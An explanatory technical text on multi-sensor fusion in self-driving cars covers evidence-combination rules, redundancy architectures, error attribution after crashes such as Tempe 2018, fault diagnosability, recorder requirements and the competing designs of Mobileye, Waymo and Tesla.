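Detectors can report a degree of belief in several possible answers instead of a yes or no. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) lists Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of Bayesian probability, among the common methods for combining such reports. The theory lets a sensor assign belief to a set of answers, such as "pedestrian or vehicle", as well as to a single answer. A sensor with no information can assign all its belief to the set of all possible answers.

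Dempster's rule combines two reports, m₁ and m₂, as follows:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K),

where the sum covers every pair of sets B and C whose overlap is exactly A. K is the total for pairs that have no overlap and so contradict each other. The rule discards the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can give badly wrong results. In a version of his example for the car, the camera gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "bag", while the lidar gives 0.99 to "vehicle" and 0.01 to "bag". The two outputs overlap only on "bag", with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other pairs are contradictory, so K is 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives "bag" a value of 1, or certainty, although each sensor gave it only 0.01.

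The result follows from the inputs. The camera's output gives a vehicle zero probability and the lidar's gives a pedestrian zero, so a bag is the only answer that both allow. Multiplying ordinary probabilities with an even prior gives the same result. The error is treating a detector's zero as proof that something is impossible. If just 0.01 of each sensor's belief is moved to the answer it had excluded, the product rule gives 49.7% each to "pedestrian" and "vehicle" and 0.5% to "bag".

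Other remedies change how the rule treats conflict. Discounting moves a fixed share of each sensor's belief to "any of these" before applying Dempster's rule. Yager's rule keeps the conflicting belief and counts it as undecided. The table gives the results for Zadeh's example in percent, and its last column gives the results when both sensors assign 99% to "pedestrian" and 1% to "bag".

| Rule | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Bag | Undecided | Pedestrian, if the sensors agree |
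|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.99 |
| Dempster, with 10% discounting | 46.9 | 46.9 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 98.8 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 98.0 |
| Average | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 99.0 |

All three alternatives avoid the false certainty, but agreement between sensors adds less confidence. Discounting leaves 1.2% doubt where Dempster's rule leaves 0.01%, and someone has to choose the discount. With averaging, two agreeing sensors never give more confidence than one. Yager's rule keeps the contradiction in the evidence visible, but the car must still act. With three sensors, the result of Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which the software combines them.

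Sensors that disagree about an object's class may still agree that the car must not hit it, and combining their reports at that coarser level can remove the conflict. In Zadeh's example, both sensors assign 99% to something the car must not hit. If each reports only "obstacle" or "bag", Dempster's rule gives 99.99% for an obstacle, and the car brakes.

### Answers that are not yes or no

A majority vote fails when every sensor gives a different answer, as when three systems estimate the position of the lane and no two agree. Averaging the estimates would let one bad estimate pull the car sideways.

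Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule that uses three systems. The primary system estimates where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian accepts the estimate, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the estimate of the third system, the fallback. The guardian fails if it accepts a bad estimate or rejects a good one. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that the combined error is of the order of ε² if each system fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent. Their presentation does not prove this, but listing the eight possible cases does.

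| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Estimate used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Primary | Right |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Primary | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Fallback | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Fallback | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Primary | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Primary | Wrong |

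Every wrong result involves at least two failures. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is exactly the same as for a majority vote, about three in a million when ε is one in 1,000.

The two rules give the same result for a yes-or-no question. In Mobileye's example, which is about braking, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. Otherwise it follows the lidar, which necessarily agrees with one of them.

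The proof requires the components to fail independently, which is harder to achieve with a guardian because its job is to judge another system's output. Suppose the guardian accepts one in ten of the primary's wrong estimates, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty lane labels. If ε is one in 1,000, these errors alone produce 100 wrong results in a million, about 33 times the rate for independent failures.

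The table also treats every estimate as either right or wrong. In practice the guardian needs a tolerance. If it accepts errors of up to 30 centimetres, the car will follow a lane estimate that is 25 centimetres off, but a tighter tolerance would make the guardian reject more good estimates. Nothing checks the fallback after a rejection, so the fallback has to be as reliable as the primary. Two estimates can also both be right and still be dangerous to combine. One system may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and a last-moment switch between them could steer the car into it. The table doesn't cover such changes over time because it describes a single decision.

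According to Werling and colleagues, BMW's system similarly switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor.

### Learned weights that engineers can inspect

Many fusion networks settle conflicts between sensors with learned weights, such as those in Grace-BEV's gate. These weights can adapt to the scene but depend on features that are hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues try to make part of this process visible with a map that gives each cell of the bird's-eye-view grid one reliability value for the camera and one for the lidar.

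They build the map by repeating their object-by-object comparison of the camera and lidar detectors on the nuScenes training scenes. Simple regression models then learn to predict each detector's success rate from three quantities that the car knows before it detects anything: the cell's distance, its direction and the density of lidar points there. A small added layer gives each sensor's features a weight proportional to

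exp(feature score) × (reliability)^λ,

and scales the two weights to add up to 1. The network learns the feature scores and the exponent λ. If the feature scores are equal, λ is 1, and the map gives the camera 0.3 and the lidar 0.6, then the camera's weight is one-third. If few lidar points return from the cell and the lidar's reliability falls to 0.1, the camera's weight rises to three-quarters. In the dusk example, the camera's evidence would then be more likely to survive.

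Cao and colleagues added the layer to four trained detectors and retrained less than 4% of each one's parameters.

| Detector | mAP before | mAP with the map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 |

The gain for GAFusion was not statistically significant, probably because that network already adapts its weights well. Further tests on BEVFusion suggest that the map's content matters. Retraining with the added layer but no map gained 0.3 points, and using a map of random values lost 0.2 points. Late fusion that weighted the detectors' scores with the same map reached 66.7 mAP, only 1.2 points more than the lidar detector alone.

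Unlike an ordinary gate, the map lets an engineer look up any cell before the car goes on the road and see which reliabilities it will supply for a given density of lidar points. If the map rates the lidar highly where the lidar often misses pedestrians, the engineer can find the error by comparing the map with recorded detections, and then correct it.

The feature scores also affect the weights, so the map alone doesn't determine how the network settles a particular conflict. In the first example above, where the map favours the lidar by two to one, a camera feature score 3 points higher than the lidar's would raise the camera's weight from 33% to 91%. The layers after the gate can change the outcome again, and the map doesn't show their effect.

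The reliabilities are also incomplete because they measure only how often each detector finds a real object. A camera that often reports objects that aren't there could still receive a high value. The same limitation affects a rule that Cao and colleagues derive from this data, which is to trust the camera when a pedestrian or traffic cone has fewer than five lidar points. In such cases, the camera was the only detector to find the object 54% to 67% of the time, but these percentages come from labelled objects, all of which were real. If the camera reports a person on a poster and the lidar returns few points, following the rule still means trusting the camera. Cao and colleagues recommend using the rule as a mild preference rather than a switch.

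The map also contains no information about weather or lighting, so it can't lower the camera's reliability value at dusk. Its values come from one pair of detectors, but the layer applies them to the features of four other networks. When Cao and colleagues changed detectors, the general pattern held but the percentages shifted. An engineer would have to measure the values again for the detectors in the car before relying on them.

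## Finding which sensor or module caused an error

After an accident, investigators need to know which sensor, model or combining rule caused the wrong output. This task, called error attribution, involves asking which input influenced the output, which component was wrong, and which change would have prevented the error. These three questions are easy to confuse.

Suppose a workshop leaves the car's lidar rotated by two degrees. At the crossing, the camera and lidar detectors both find the pedestrian, but the lidar places her about a metre to one side, outside the car's path. The fusion rule takes positions from the lidar, so the car doesn't brake. The three questions then have different answers:

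- **Influence:** The lidar determined the outcome. If the rule had used the camera's position, the car would have braked.
- **Fault:** The calibration was wrong. The lidar and its detector both worked correctly.
- **Remedy:** Correct calibration would have prevented the error, but so would a rule that slows the car whenever two sensors place the same person a metre apart.

An engineer who looked only at influence might replace a healthy lidar.

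### Replaying a late-fusion decision

In late fusion, a recorder can store each channel's reports, which reports the software matched, which rule it applied and the rule's output. An investigator first runs the recorded reports through the same software to check that they reproduce the recorded output, then compares each report with what was there, using video and measurements of the site. The investigator can then change one report at a time and run the rule again.

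In the earlier example of Chair and Varshney's weighted rule, the probability of a pedestrian was 13% when only the camera detected one and 92% when both the camera and the lidar did. If the car brakes when the probability reaches 50%, the lidar's output determined whether it braked in these two cases.

A missed pedestrian does not by itself show that the lidar was faulty, because a lidar detector with a 10% miss rate will sometimes miss one while working as specified. But if the log shows that the lidar returned no points at all, the system had two faults: the lidar had stopped working, and a rule treated the missing data as evidence that no pedestrian was there.

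Investigators can also replay a jointly trained network and change its inputs. But without separate camera and lidar outputs, they can compare only the final output with the true scene. The replay can therefore confirm that the network was wrong without showing which part failed.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

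The NTSB used a playback of the recorded sensor data to reconstruct what the system did. The table is based on its timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar: unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
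| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | Lidar: bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system reported no sensor failures during the trip, and the decisive errors came after detection. By 5.2 seconds before impact, both radar and lidar had detected something, so a vote on whether an object was present would have given the right answer.

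The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Detecting sideways movement requires at least two positions. Without that history, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

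At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would take harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. The system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

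The lidar influenced the predicted path most, since its data produced nearly every classification in the timeline. But the main technical faults were in classification, tracking, path prediction and the braking rules. The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of operators. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds.

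Several changes could have prevented the crash without correcting the tracking. Uber's system switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

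Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This shows the sensors had recorded enough information to avoid the crash. However, the new software included many changes, so the replay doesn't show which of them was sufficient.

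Even with detailed recordings, it is hard to establish exactly what each sensor contributed. In the NTSB's timeline, radar makes the first detection and lidar follows 0.4 seconds later, but according to the analysis in the same report, lidar, radar and camera detected an object at 5.6 seconds. The timeline doesn't attribute any classification to a camera.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

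For a jointly trained model, researchers often estimate influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Each sensor is a player, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the sensors in the set S. With p sensors, the credit for sensor m is

φ(m) = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and m) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other sensors, including the empty set. This is the average amount that the sensor adds over every order in which the sensors could arrive.

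Suppose a detector scores 0 with no sensor, 0.2 with only the camera, 0.6 with only the lidar and 0.7 with both. The camera raises the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after the lidar, so its credit is the average, 0.15. The lidar raises the score by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its credit is 0.55. The two credits add up to the joint score of 0.7.

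The meaning of each modality's credit depends on the score used. In the usual version, described by *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), the score is predictive performance, so the credit measures how useful each modality is on average. To explain a single error, an investigator needs the score to be the model's output in that case. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) uses this kind of score for a model that predicts sentiment from text, sound and video. Its score with no input is the prediction the model has learned to make without data, which need not be zero.

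Suppose that neither sensor helps alone but the two together always succeed, as in the earlier delivery truck example, where the directions in the image and the lidar data had to match. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each sensor gets a credit of 0.5. If the model later fails on such a scene, we can't tell from the equal split which sensor, if either, was wrong.

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits each modality with what it adds alone and reports the joint effect separately as an interaction. For the car, this interaction is v(both) − v(camera) − v(lidar) + v(none). Ordinary Shapley values split it equally between the two sensors.

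| Example | Shapley value, camera | Shapley value, lidar | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors with overlapping evidence | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Evidence only in the combination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The negative interaction in the first row shows that the sensors partly duplicate each other. The second row shows that all the useful evidence comes from combining them. Reporting the interaction is more informative than an equal split, but it still measures only influence. A high credit for the lidar could mean that its data were wrong, or that the data were right and the layers after the join processed them incorrectly.

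The credit also depends on how engineers train the model. *Merit* (2026) reports Shapley values for models that decode a person's attention from brain signals (EEG) and four other inputs. EEG alone raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points over a model with no input. In seven versions of the joint model, EEG's credit ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 points, although all seven were between 70% and 73% accurate. Shapley values therefore describe a sensor's role in one trained network, and an investigator would have to calculate them for the exact version in the car.

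### Why deleting a sensor can mislead

Calculating v(camera) requires running the network without lidar. The simplest method is to replace the lidar data with zeros, but a network trained only with working sensors has never received such input. Its output then reflects both the loss of lidar information and the effect of unfamiliar input.

Liu and colleagues' original BEVFusion collapses without lidar. If the score with neither sensor is zero, Zhang and colleagues' measurements give the camera a Shapley value of 5.4 mAP in that network and 18.8 mAP in Grace-BEV, the version redesigned to work without lidar. Both networks receive the same images. The lower value correctly describes how the original network behaves when its lidar goes blank, but greatly understates how much useful information the images contain.

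The opposite error is to credit an input that carries no observed information, which *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls "phantom attribution". For example, a model might give weight to the blank entry for a scan that a patient never had.

One check is to remove an input and retrain the network so that it is used to the blank data. However, this measures how well a new network could perform without the sensor, rather than how the network in the crash used it. If the camera and lidar provide redundant information, retraining without the camera may barely reduce accuracy, even if the original network relied heavily on the images.

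Another option is to replace the input with realistic data. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) tests attribution methods with controlled swaps of sound and video. A good method should give more credit to the input that carries the evidence for the event the model mentions. Replacement data that is realistic on its own can still be unrealistic when combined with the rest of the input. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a distant pedestrian receives the lidar point count of a nearby truck.

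Hasić and colleagues use generative models to make small, realistic edits to an image and its text until a classifier changes its answer. They then restore the original image and the original text one at a time and measure the effect of each. They tested this on classifiers for which they knew in advance which modality should matter. Each input combined a coloured digit with a text record containing a number. One classifier had learned to predict the digit and another the number. For both, the method identified the modality that mattered on every input tested.

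They also planted shortcuts in the training data. In the digit dataset, a small mark in the corner of the image revealed the answer for 2% of inputs. In the dataset of medical images and reports, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal result in 6% of studies. The method ranks cases by how unusual their attribution is. It ranked a shortcut case as more unusual than an ordinary one in 98.7% of comparisons for the digits and 100% for the medical studies.

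These are strong results for finding rare planted shortcuts, but the method compares each case with the model's usual behaviour, so a shortcut that the model uses all the time could look normal. Hasić and colleagues also stress that a dominant modality is not necessarily a fault, since an image may contain the decisive evidence. Their edits show which part of the image changed the answer, so a person can judge whether that part should have mattered.

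Joint training also makes it harder to trace a fault to its origin. *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (Altinses and Schwung, 2025) analyses networks that compress several inputs into one shared representation and then reconstruct each input from it. Each encoder's training signal depends on the reconstruction errors for all the inputs. If a car's joint network works similarly, bad lidar data during training could damage the camera encoder, and an investigator who found the faulty encoder would still not have found the cause.

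### How many faults consistency checks can identify

When separate modules check one another, the pattern of agreement and disagreement can sometimes identify the faulty ones. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a theory that Preparata, Metze and Chien developed for networks of computer processors. A healthy module gives correct results when it tests another, while a faulty one may give any result. A system of n modules is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than t are faulty. This holds exactly when three conditions are met:

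- There are at least 2t + 1 modules.
- At least t other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

A system with only a camera and a lidar cannot be sure of identifying even one fault (t = 0). Three modules that all test one another can identify one fault. More modules help only if enough tests connect them. Five modules in a ring, each testing only the next, can still identify only one fault.

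Antonante and colleagues work through a larger example with 11 modules that estimate a car's position from GPS, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. At least two other modules test each one, so the first two conditions would allow two faults. But one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, which breaks the last condition, so identification is guaranteed for only one fault.

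Comparing results over time adds more tests. In part of the same example, linking three successive sets of readings raised the number of identifiable faults from one to three. However, a faulty module counts as a separate fault at each moment, so one module that stays faulty throughout accounts for all three.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested the approach on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They monitored four modules: the lidar, camera and radar detectors, and the late-fusion step that merges their results. They ran three tests on each pair of modules, 18 in all. The three tests check whether the two modules report the same number of obstacles, whether they place matched obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether they give matched obstacles the same class.

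The number of faults that the tests are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

| Reliability of each test | Faults that can always be identified |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever either of the compared outputs is wrong | 5 |
| May pass when both outputs are wrong | 3 |
| May pass when either output is wrong | 0 |

These are counts of separate failure modes, not of sensors. If one detector puts an obstacle in the wrong place and also gives it the wrong class, that counts as two faults.

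The middle row is realistic for detectors that share training data or other weaknesses, but the experiment's tests could be even weaker. A camera detector that misses one pedestrian and reports one that isn't there reports the correct number of obstacles, so it can pass the first test. The rotated lidar in the opening example would also pass, because its one-metre error is below the 2.5-metre limit.

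Antonante and colleagues therefore also used methods that estimate the most probable faults. The best of these correctly classified 96.7% of possible faults in the modules' outputs as present or absent, and 83.0% of those in the modules themselves. A simple rule that always assigns the fault to the less reliable of two disagreeing sensors scored 94.7% and 85.6%, so the more complex method offered little advantage. Most possible faults are absent at any given moment, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

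The experiment also labelled a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong, so a fusion module that correctly merged bad detections still counted as faulty. The figures therefore show how well the monitor found wrong outputs, but not how well it distinguished a module's own mistakes from errors in its input.

In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it, the camera did not, and the disagreement triggered an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But when the deer briefly left the radar's field of view, both the camera and the lidar missed it, and the alarm stopped because the two remaining detectors agreed.

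### Causes that separate channels can hide

Late fusion can show which channel gave a wrong answer, but each channel may still contain a neural network whose reasoning is hard to trace. Some causes also lie outside the individual channels:

- **Calibration:** A rotated sensor produces normal-looking detections in the wrong place, so investigators need the calibration values as well as the detections.
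- **Clocks:** If a sensor's clock is wrong, so are the timestamps in the log, and detections from different moments can appear simultaneous. Only an independent time reference can reveal this reliably.
- **Labels:** If a group such as wheelchair users is missing from the labels, the log may show two apparently healthy channels agreeing that the road is empty. The evidence of the fault is in the company's training data.
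- **Matching:** When the software pairs the wrong detections in a crowd, a log without the pairings can make the result look like errors by the detectors.

A joint network also has the first three problems. Its learned layers associate features from different sensors too, but they don't produce an explicit list of pairs that an investigator could check.

### What a recorder has to keep

Investigators could use the recordings from Tempe to follow the system's classifications and predicted paths almost moment by moment, and Uber could test later software on the same sensor data. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules would have been much less useful. They kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the module that monitors driver assistance recorded nothing about the impact because Uber's system had switched the assistance off.

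The requirements below follow from the faults described above.

| Design | What to keep | What it allows investigators to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Sensor data in the form the software received them | What was visible, and what the software does in a replay |
| Both | Capture times and clock status | Whether the data came from the same moment |
| Both | Calibration values and map version | Whether positions were correctly aligned |
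| Both | Exact software, network weights and settings | Whether the replay matches the original run |
| Both | Sensor health and any sensor excluded | Whether the system relied on a failed sensor |
| Both | Object tracks, predicted paths, braking commands and alerts | Whether the error came after detection, as at Tempe |
| Late fusion | Every channel's detections, including low-scoring ones | Which channel missed or misplaced the object |
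| Late fusion | Pairings, the rule applied and its result | Whether matching or the rule caused the error |
| Joint network | Features before and after the join, or enough data to recompute them | Where evidence of the object disappeared |

The company also has to keep the training data and labels for every version of the network it puts on the road, since the car's recorder can't show what data it was trained on.

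Storage is a bigger problem for a joint network than for a late-fusion system. A two-megapixel colour camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 180 megabytes of uncompressed data per second. A list of 100 objects, with 20 numbers for each and ten updates a second, takes about 0.08 megabytes per second. A late-fusion system can therefore store hours of its channels' object lists in the space needed for a few seconds of video. These lists are enough to replay the combining rule, but finding out why a detector missed someone requires the original sensor data in either design. Compressed video saves space, but compression changes the pixels, so a network may produce a different output in the replay than it did on the road.

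## Three designs in automated driving and the case for each

Mobileye, Waymo and Tesla are developing self-driving cars that use sensors in three different ways. Mobileye processes data from two groups of sensors with separate software and combines the results late. Waymo combines camera, lidar and radar features inside one network. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Each company argues that its own design is safer and has a commercial interest in saying so.

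### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye has built two kinds of development car, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company runs them as separate fleets to make sure each subsystem can work without the other. Each subsystem builds a full model of the car's surroundings. A production car carries both, with the cameras as the main system and the radar and lidar as a backup.

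The company's argument has four premises:

1. A car without a driver must be several orders of magnitude safer than a human driver.
2. Demonstrating this for a system that fuses its sensors before it models the road takes hundreds of millions of hours of data, and each software update requires the same again.
3. Two channels that can each drive alone will rarely fail at the same moment.
4. Engineers can therefore validate each channel separately, with tens of thousands of hours of data.

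Mobileye concludes that separate channels make the car safer and bring it to market sooner. It also claims that the mean time between failures is "significantly higher" with the combined channels than with the camera channel alone, but gives no figure. How much data this approach saves is also uncertain, since the 2020 post puts the amount needed for a fused system at "millions" of hours instead of hundreds of millions.

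The argument resembles the 3cp² bound, but with two channels. If each channel fails once in 20,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 400 million hours.

That calculation covers only misses, and it assumes that either channel can trigger the brakes, so the car also brakes for false detections from either one. If each channel falsely detects a dangerous obstacle once in 20,000 hours, the car brakes hard for no reason about once in 10,000 hours. Mobileye's primary-guardian-fallback rule reduces both misses and false detections, but it needs three reliable systems.

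Both channels also pass their models of the road through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal definition of safe driving. If that definition assumes too short a stopping distance, both channels will accept the same unsafe gap. But separate models of the road can protect against classification and tracking errors like those behind the Tempe crash, whereas a spare sensor feeding the same software would not.

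The safety target determines how much dependence the design can tolerate. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a thousandfold improvement on human drivers. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets a lower statistical bar, requiring a mean time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers. It also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risk and the company to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

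Suppose the statistical target is one failure in a million hours and each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. The dependence factor c can then be as high as 100, compared with a limit of about 1.7 in the 2017 calculation, so the design meets the target even if 1% of one channel's failures coincide with a failure of the other. This weaker independence assumption is much easier to believe, and about three million hours without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that the design meets the target. But three million hours without a failure would also validate a fused system directly, so the less strict target weakens Mobileye's second premise.

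### The software that combines the channels

The component that chooses between the two channels can fail even when both are right. *Savvy* (2024), which proposes another safety architecture for automated vehicles, describes this difficulty in Simplex, an older design in which a high-assurance system takes control from a more capable but complex one when safety is at risk. The logic that decides when to take over is itself complex because it has to balance safety against performance.

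A flaw in the software that combines the two channels can cancel the benefit of redundancy. Suppose the channels fail together once in 400 million hours, but the combining software fails once in 10 million. The car then fails about once in 9.8 million hours, and improving either channel would hardly change that figure. Because every decision passes through the combining software, tens of thousands of hours of data can't demonstrate its reliability.

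Mobileye's two accounts of True Redundancy do not address this objection. A good reply would be that the software that combines the channels can be simple enough to verify by analysis and exhaustive testing, without long test drives. That is plausible for BMW's voter, which only counts requests to brake, but less so for software that must match objects between two models of the road, choose a path and switch smoothly from one channel's plan to the other's.

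Shashua also claims that if one subsystem fails, a car with this design can carry on with the other, whereas a car with low-level fusion has to stop driving immediately. That is true of this design if the car detects the failure, but the claim about low-level fusion is too strong. Grace-BEV can lose its lidar and still match a camera-only detector, and Waymo has shown a car with a blocked camera driving itself home.

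### Where Waymo joins its sensors

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects, information about what they are, and embeddings (arrays of learned features). A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets camera images of rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that looks clear. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

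This description does not specify whether the encoder joins raw measurements or features. In an August 2026 talk, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that each kind of sensor runs through its own encoder before the data merge (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026). The design therefore joins features, which makes it intermediate fusion.

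Waymo also trains it jointly. Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the error signal passes back through all the layers, so each one can learn whatever helps with the final driving task. Modality dominance arises in joint training, and Waymo does not explain in its posts how it prevents this.

In a Google DeepMind podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Waymo* (2025), Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke explained how the system handles disagreement between sensors. When the host asked which sensor has the final say, he answered, "It's not like they're voting", and compared the sensors to a pair of eyes. The left eye sees the nose on the right and the right eye sees it on the left, and the brain merges the two views instead of choosing one.

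The comparison fits sensors that place the same pedestrian in slightly different positions, but it fits less well when the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar detects nothing. Vanhoucke also said that adding information from different sources, even noisy information, provably improves the estimate. This is true of an ideal estimator, but Chen and colleagues' early-fusion network missed more pedestrians by day than a detector that used only the colour images.

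### What Waymo's safety check can catch

Waymo checks every path its joint network proposes before the car can follow it. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer", a separate AI-based system that compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company contrasts this with pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates.

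The protection depends on where the validation layer gets its information. Suppose the encoder misses the pedestrian at the crossing and the decoder plans to drive straight on. That path stays within physical limits and hits nothing on the list of objects, so a check that uses the same list would approve it.

The 2025 post suggests that the layer depends at least partly on the main network. According to the post, safety checks during driving are based on the encoder's structured outputs, such as objects, and the decoder produces signals for validating paths. Such checks can stop a bad plan, but Waymo does not describe a second perception channel that could find a pedestrian the first one missed. *Connected Dependability Cage* applies its voter and non-AI fallback to perception itself, whereas earlier versions of the architecture monitored the whole driving pipeline.

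Waymo's offline evaluation has a similar link. A model called the Critic searches recordings and simulations for bad driving, and Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapts the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model is poor at recognising some kind of road user, the Critic may miss the errors it should report, just as language models that grade other models accept mistakes they would have made themselves. Waymo says it supplements these automatic evaluations with expert human judgment, which should catch some of the missed errors.

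### Dolgov's case against cameras alone

Dolgov and Vanhoucke both concede that people drive using only their eyes, and that cameras are therefore a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for a car that roughly matches a human driver. They disagree with Tesla about a car that has no driver and must be far safer than a person.

Dolgov measures the distance to that goal in "nines" of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on). Each nine takes roughly ten times the effort of the one before. A design can improve quickly through the first few nines and then level off below what a driverless car needs, and its early progress doesn't show that this will happen. He argues that weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". A company that wants driverless cars should therefore choose its sensors for the reliability they can eventually reach.

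His evidence is a series of recordings. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera showed almost nothing, while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. Other clips show people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. In the last clip, a branch caught on the car and the wipers could not remove it, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

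These cases support the physical part of the argument, that software can't recover a pedestrian from an image that contains no trace of one. But they don't show where the safety of a camera-only car levels off. Such a car could slow down or pull over in a dust storm, which would make trips longer and the car less available, but not necessarily less safe. Waymo also chose the examples. Thirumalai told Axios that, in training, visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed, but the article includes no figures.

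In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov described EMMA, a Waymo research project that adapted a general vision-language model to turn camera images into a path for the car. He said it drove well in ordinary conditions but was "orders of magnitude" away from what a driverless service needs. EMMA also lacked the structured outputs and simulation training that Waymo uses in its cars, so its shortfall can't be attributed to the missing lidar and radar alone.

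None of this favours intermediate fusion over late fusion. A separate lidar channel would also have detected the pedestrian in the dust, as long as the combining rule did not let the blinded camera's output override the lidar's. Dolgov says that the three kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other", which agrees with Mobileye's complaint that fused sensors are complementary instead of redundant. The car with the branch falls somewhere between complementary and redundant, because it had enough redundancy to get home but did not stay in service.

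### Tesla's case for removing radar

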